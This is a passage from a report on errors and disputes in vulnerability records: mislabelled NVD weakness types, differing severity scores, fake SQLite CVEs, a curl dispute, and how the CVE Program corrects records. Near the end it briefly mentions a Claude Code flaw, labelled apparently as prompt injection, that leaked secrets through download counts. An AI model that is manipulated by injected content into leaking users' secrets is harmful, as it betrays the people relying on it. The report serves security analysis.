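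The NVD's label matched the tool's exactly in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, the NVD's label was different but defensible, for example because two types overlap. In 3.6%, the NVD's label contradicted the evidence. The researchers reviewed those 564 cases by hand and confirmed that 434 of the labels were wrong, or 2.8% of the whole sample.

The confirmed errors are the most reliable of these figures. On a test set of 100 flaws, the tool chose the right type 85% of the time, so some of its disagreements with the NVD were probably its own mistakes. Some of the labels it accepted may also be wrong, and the researchers did not review those in the same way. The study covers ordinary open-source flaws, so rates for AI products could differ.

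A common error was to record a flaw's consequence instead of its cause. In CVE-2026-26014, a program could reuse a number that had to be unique for its encryption to be secure, which could let an attacker discover a secret key. The NVD listed the type as exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200). A developer would have known what to fix if the type had been listed as reuse of the number (CWE-323).

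Most mistakes would be hard to correct with a simple rule. The 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right types, and about 95% of those pairs occurred only once. Critical flaws were labelled no more accurately than medium ones. The organisation that assigned the identifier (the CNA) was the best predictor of a label's reliability, so a security team could check records from some CNAs more carefully than others.

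Labels differ between databases more often than they are clearly wrong. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compared flaws that had a weakness type in both the NVD and Red Hat's database, and found different types for 44.3% of them. In one example, the NVD chose a specific kind of memory error and Red Hat chose the broader group that contains it. Both labels could be accurate, but a search for either one would miss the other organisation's record.

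Severity scores differ too. Zhang and colleagues studied 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and a CNA had scored. Each score is based on eight questions, such as whether an attack needs any action by the user. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the CNA and the NVD answered at least one question differently on at least half of the flaws they had both scored. One different answer can change a flaw's severity level.

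Zhang and colleagues discussed these differences with the NVD, six CNA representatives and the group that maintains the scoring system. They identified eight causes and concluded that differing is sometimes the right choice. They also found that agreement had improved since 2025.

### How people correct a record

The CVE Program has two main ways to mark a questionable record. "Rejected" is a state that means the record should not be used. "Disputed" is a tag on a record that stays published, and the program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* explains that the tag can be temporary or indefinite.

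A CNA may reject a published record if it finds that no vulnerability exists or that two records describe the same one, but it must explain why. The rules recommend correcting important errors that don't warrant rejection, though a CNA may consider the effort of an update and the age of the record, so an old record with a misleading weakness type may stay as it is.

Rejection after publication is rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counted rejected and disputed records for three years. Its table separates the rejected records that once had a dispute tag from the others.

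| Year in the identifier | All records | Published, then rejected without a dispute tag | Disputed, then rejected | Still disputed in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 69 | 17 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 108 | 82 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 85 | 18 | 120 |

Each year, CNAs withdrew fewer than one in 200 records after publication. Beardsley suggests that most CVEs may be sound, or that disputing them may be so hard that few people try. The counts are consistent with both explanations. They also don't measure how often weakness types are wrong, because a CNA can correct a type without rejecting the record.

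Disputes can take months. In December 2025, a researcher reported that curl could accept the wrong website's security certificate if the address began with a dot. Stenberg's team fixed the bug that month but decided an attack was too unlikely to justify a CVE. The researcher took the case to MITRE, which contacted the project in February, May and June 2026. Stenberg says he gave much the same answer each time. MITRE agreed with him on 24 June, more than four months after it first asked.

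According to the CVE Program's Board minutes for 7 January 2026, a vendor CNA decided that a reported issue was not a vulnerability. Another CNA challenged the decision on a researcher's behalf and eventually published a record itself. Board members agreed that the programme relies too heavily on email threads between organisations, which make it hard to follow a case or look up its history.

The Board has also disagreed about records that stay disputed indefinitely. According to the CVE Program's minutes of the Board's meeting on 1 October 2025, some members suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to keep both sides' views on the record and let users decide.

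A final decision would help companies whose software checks only whether a record exists. But some disputes depend on how people use a product, so no single answer would suit everyone. The certificate bug in curl might matter to a company that uses unusual internal addresses, though it is negligible for almost everyone else. In such cases, keeping both explanations is better, provided that scanners display them.

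A dispute tag was also a poor fit for the SQLite fakes, which nobody had checked before publication. Later that October, Board members discussed marking whether anyone had validated a report, separately from whether anyone disputed it. The CVE Program's minutes describe CVE as "attestation based", meaning it relies on what the requester states. A validation field would have shown users that the fakes were unchecked before anybody had time to dispute them.

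SQLite's developers had little control over the records. Hipp, the project's founder, says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted them and withdrew the fakes only after other people objected. The current rules recommend notifying a product's supplier, but they let a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, skip this if the supplier is not a CNA. SQLite could apply to become a CNA, as curl did to avoid bogus CVEs, but Hipp thinks that would involve too much process.

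NIST's analysts can reanalyse an NVD record, such as after a CNA changes it, but the later label is not always better. Nong and colleagues found cases where an NVD update added a wrong weakness type to a record that already had the right one.

Editors of the AI Incident Database correct records by revising their own text and adding later reports, as they did for Incident 1628 when Anthropic changed its explanation. The earlier news stories stayed attached, so readers can see how the account developed.

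### Would a different label have changed the response?

Several of these cases suggest that labels constrain people less than the theory predicts. On 28 July, a Red Hat employee opened a Fedora bug report about another fake SQLite vulnerability (Nair, 2026, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*). The engineer assigned to it, Petr Khartskhaev, compared the claim with SQLite's code, tried the sample attack and closed the report as "not a bug" within five hours. MITRE rejected the CVE record three days later.

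The curl dispute also did not affect the repair, because the project had fixed the bug before MITRE got involved. But the decision not to assign a CVE could have affected curl's users, who received no alert telling them to update.

Users often consult other information as well. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that an organisation cannot tell from a CVE record which flaw to fix first. It also needs to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they could reach it on the organisation's own systems. The Dutch agency's copy of CVE-2026-51302 included some information of this kind, showing a forecast of about a 0.5% chance of exploitation beside the maximum severity score.

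*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes a survey of people who score vulnerabilities. Almost half considered severity scores inconsistent, but more than 70% would keep using CVSS. They may treat a score as a rough guide, which would limit the damage from a wrong one.

Automated repair could change which labels matter. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the forum that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. If a company uses AI to repair every reported flaw, the severity score hardly matters. But the decision to publish a record matters more, because a fake flaw would enter the same queue as the real ones.

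The SQLite case may also make correction look easier than it usually is. Anyone can download SQLite's code and test a claim about it, but outsiders have a much harder time checking a label such as "misalignment" when the developer holds the transcripts.

To show that a label causes a response, researchers would need to compare cases that differ only in the label, most simply through an experiment. They could give security teams the same description of the Claude Code flaw that leaked secrets through download counts, and randomly label it "permissive list" for some teams and "prompt injection" for others. If the second group more often reviewed which documents the assistant could read, the label would have caused the difference. The same method could test whether regulators ask different questions about a "misconfiguration" and a "misalignment" when the facts are identical.

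Existing records offer a more realistic but less controlled test. Researchers could take the pairs of flaws that one CNA described identically but scored differently, and measure how quickly companies installed the fixes. Faster fixes for the higher-scored flaws would suggest that the score mattered. However, the CNA may have had good unpublished reasons for scoring them differently, so researchers would also need to check the code.

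Researchers would have to follow cases after a correction to find out whether a label persists. They could compare companies whose scanners picked up the SQLite rejections on 31 July with those whose scanners picked them up later. If the two groups were otherwise similar and the second kept working on the invented flaws for longer, the delay in copying the correction would be the likely cause.
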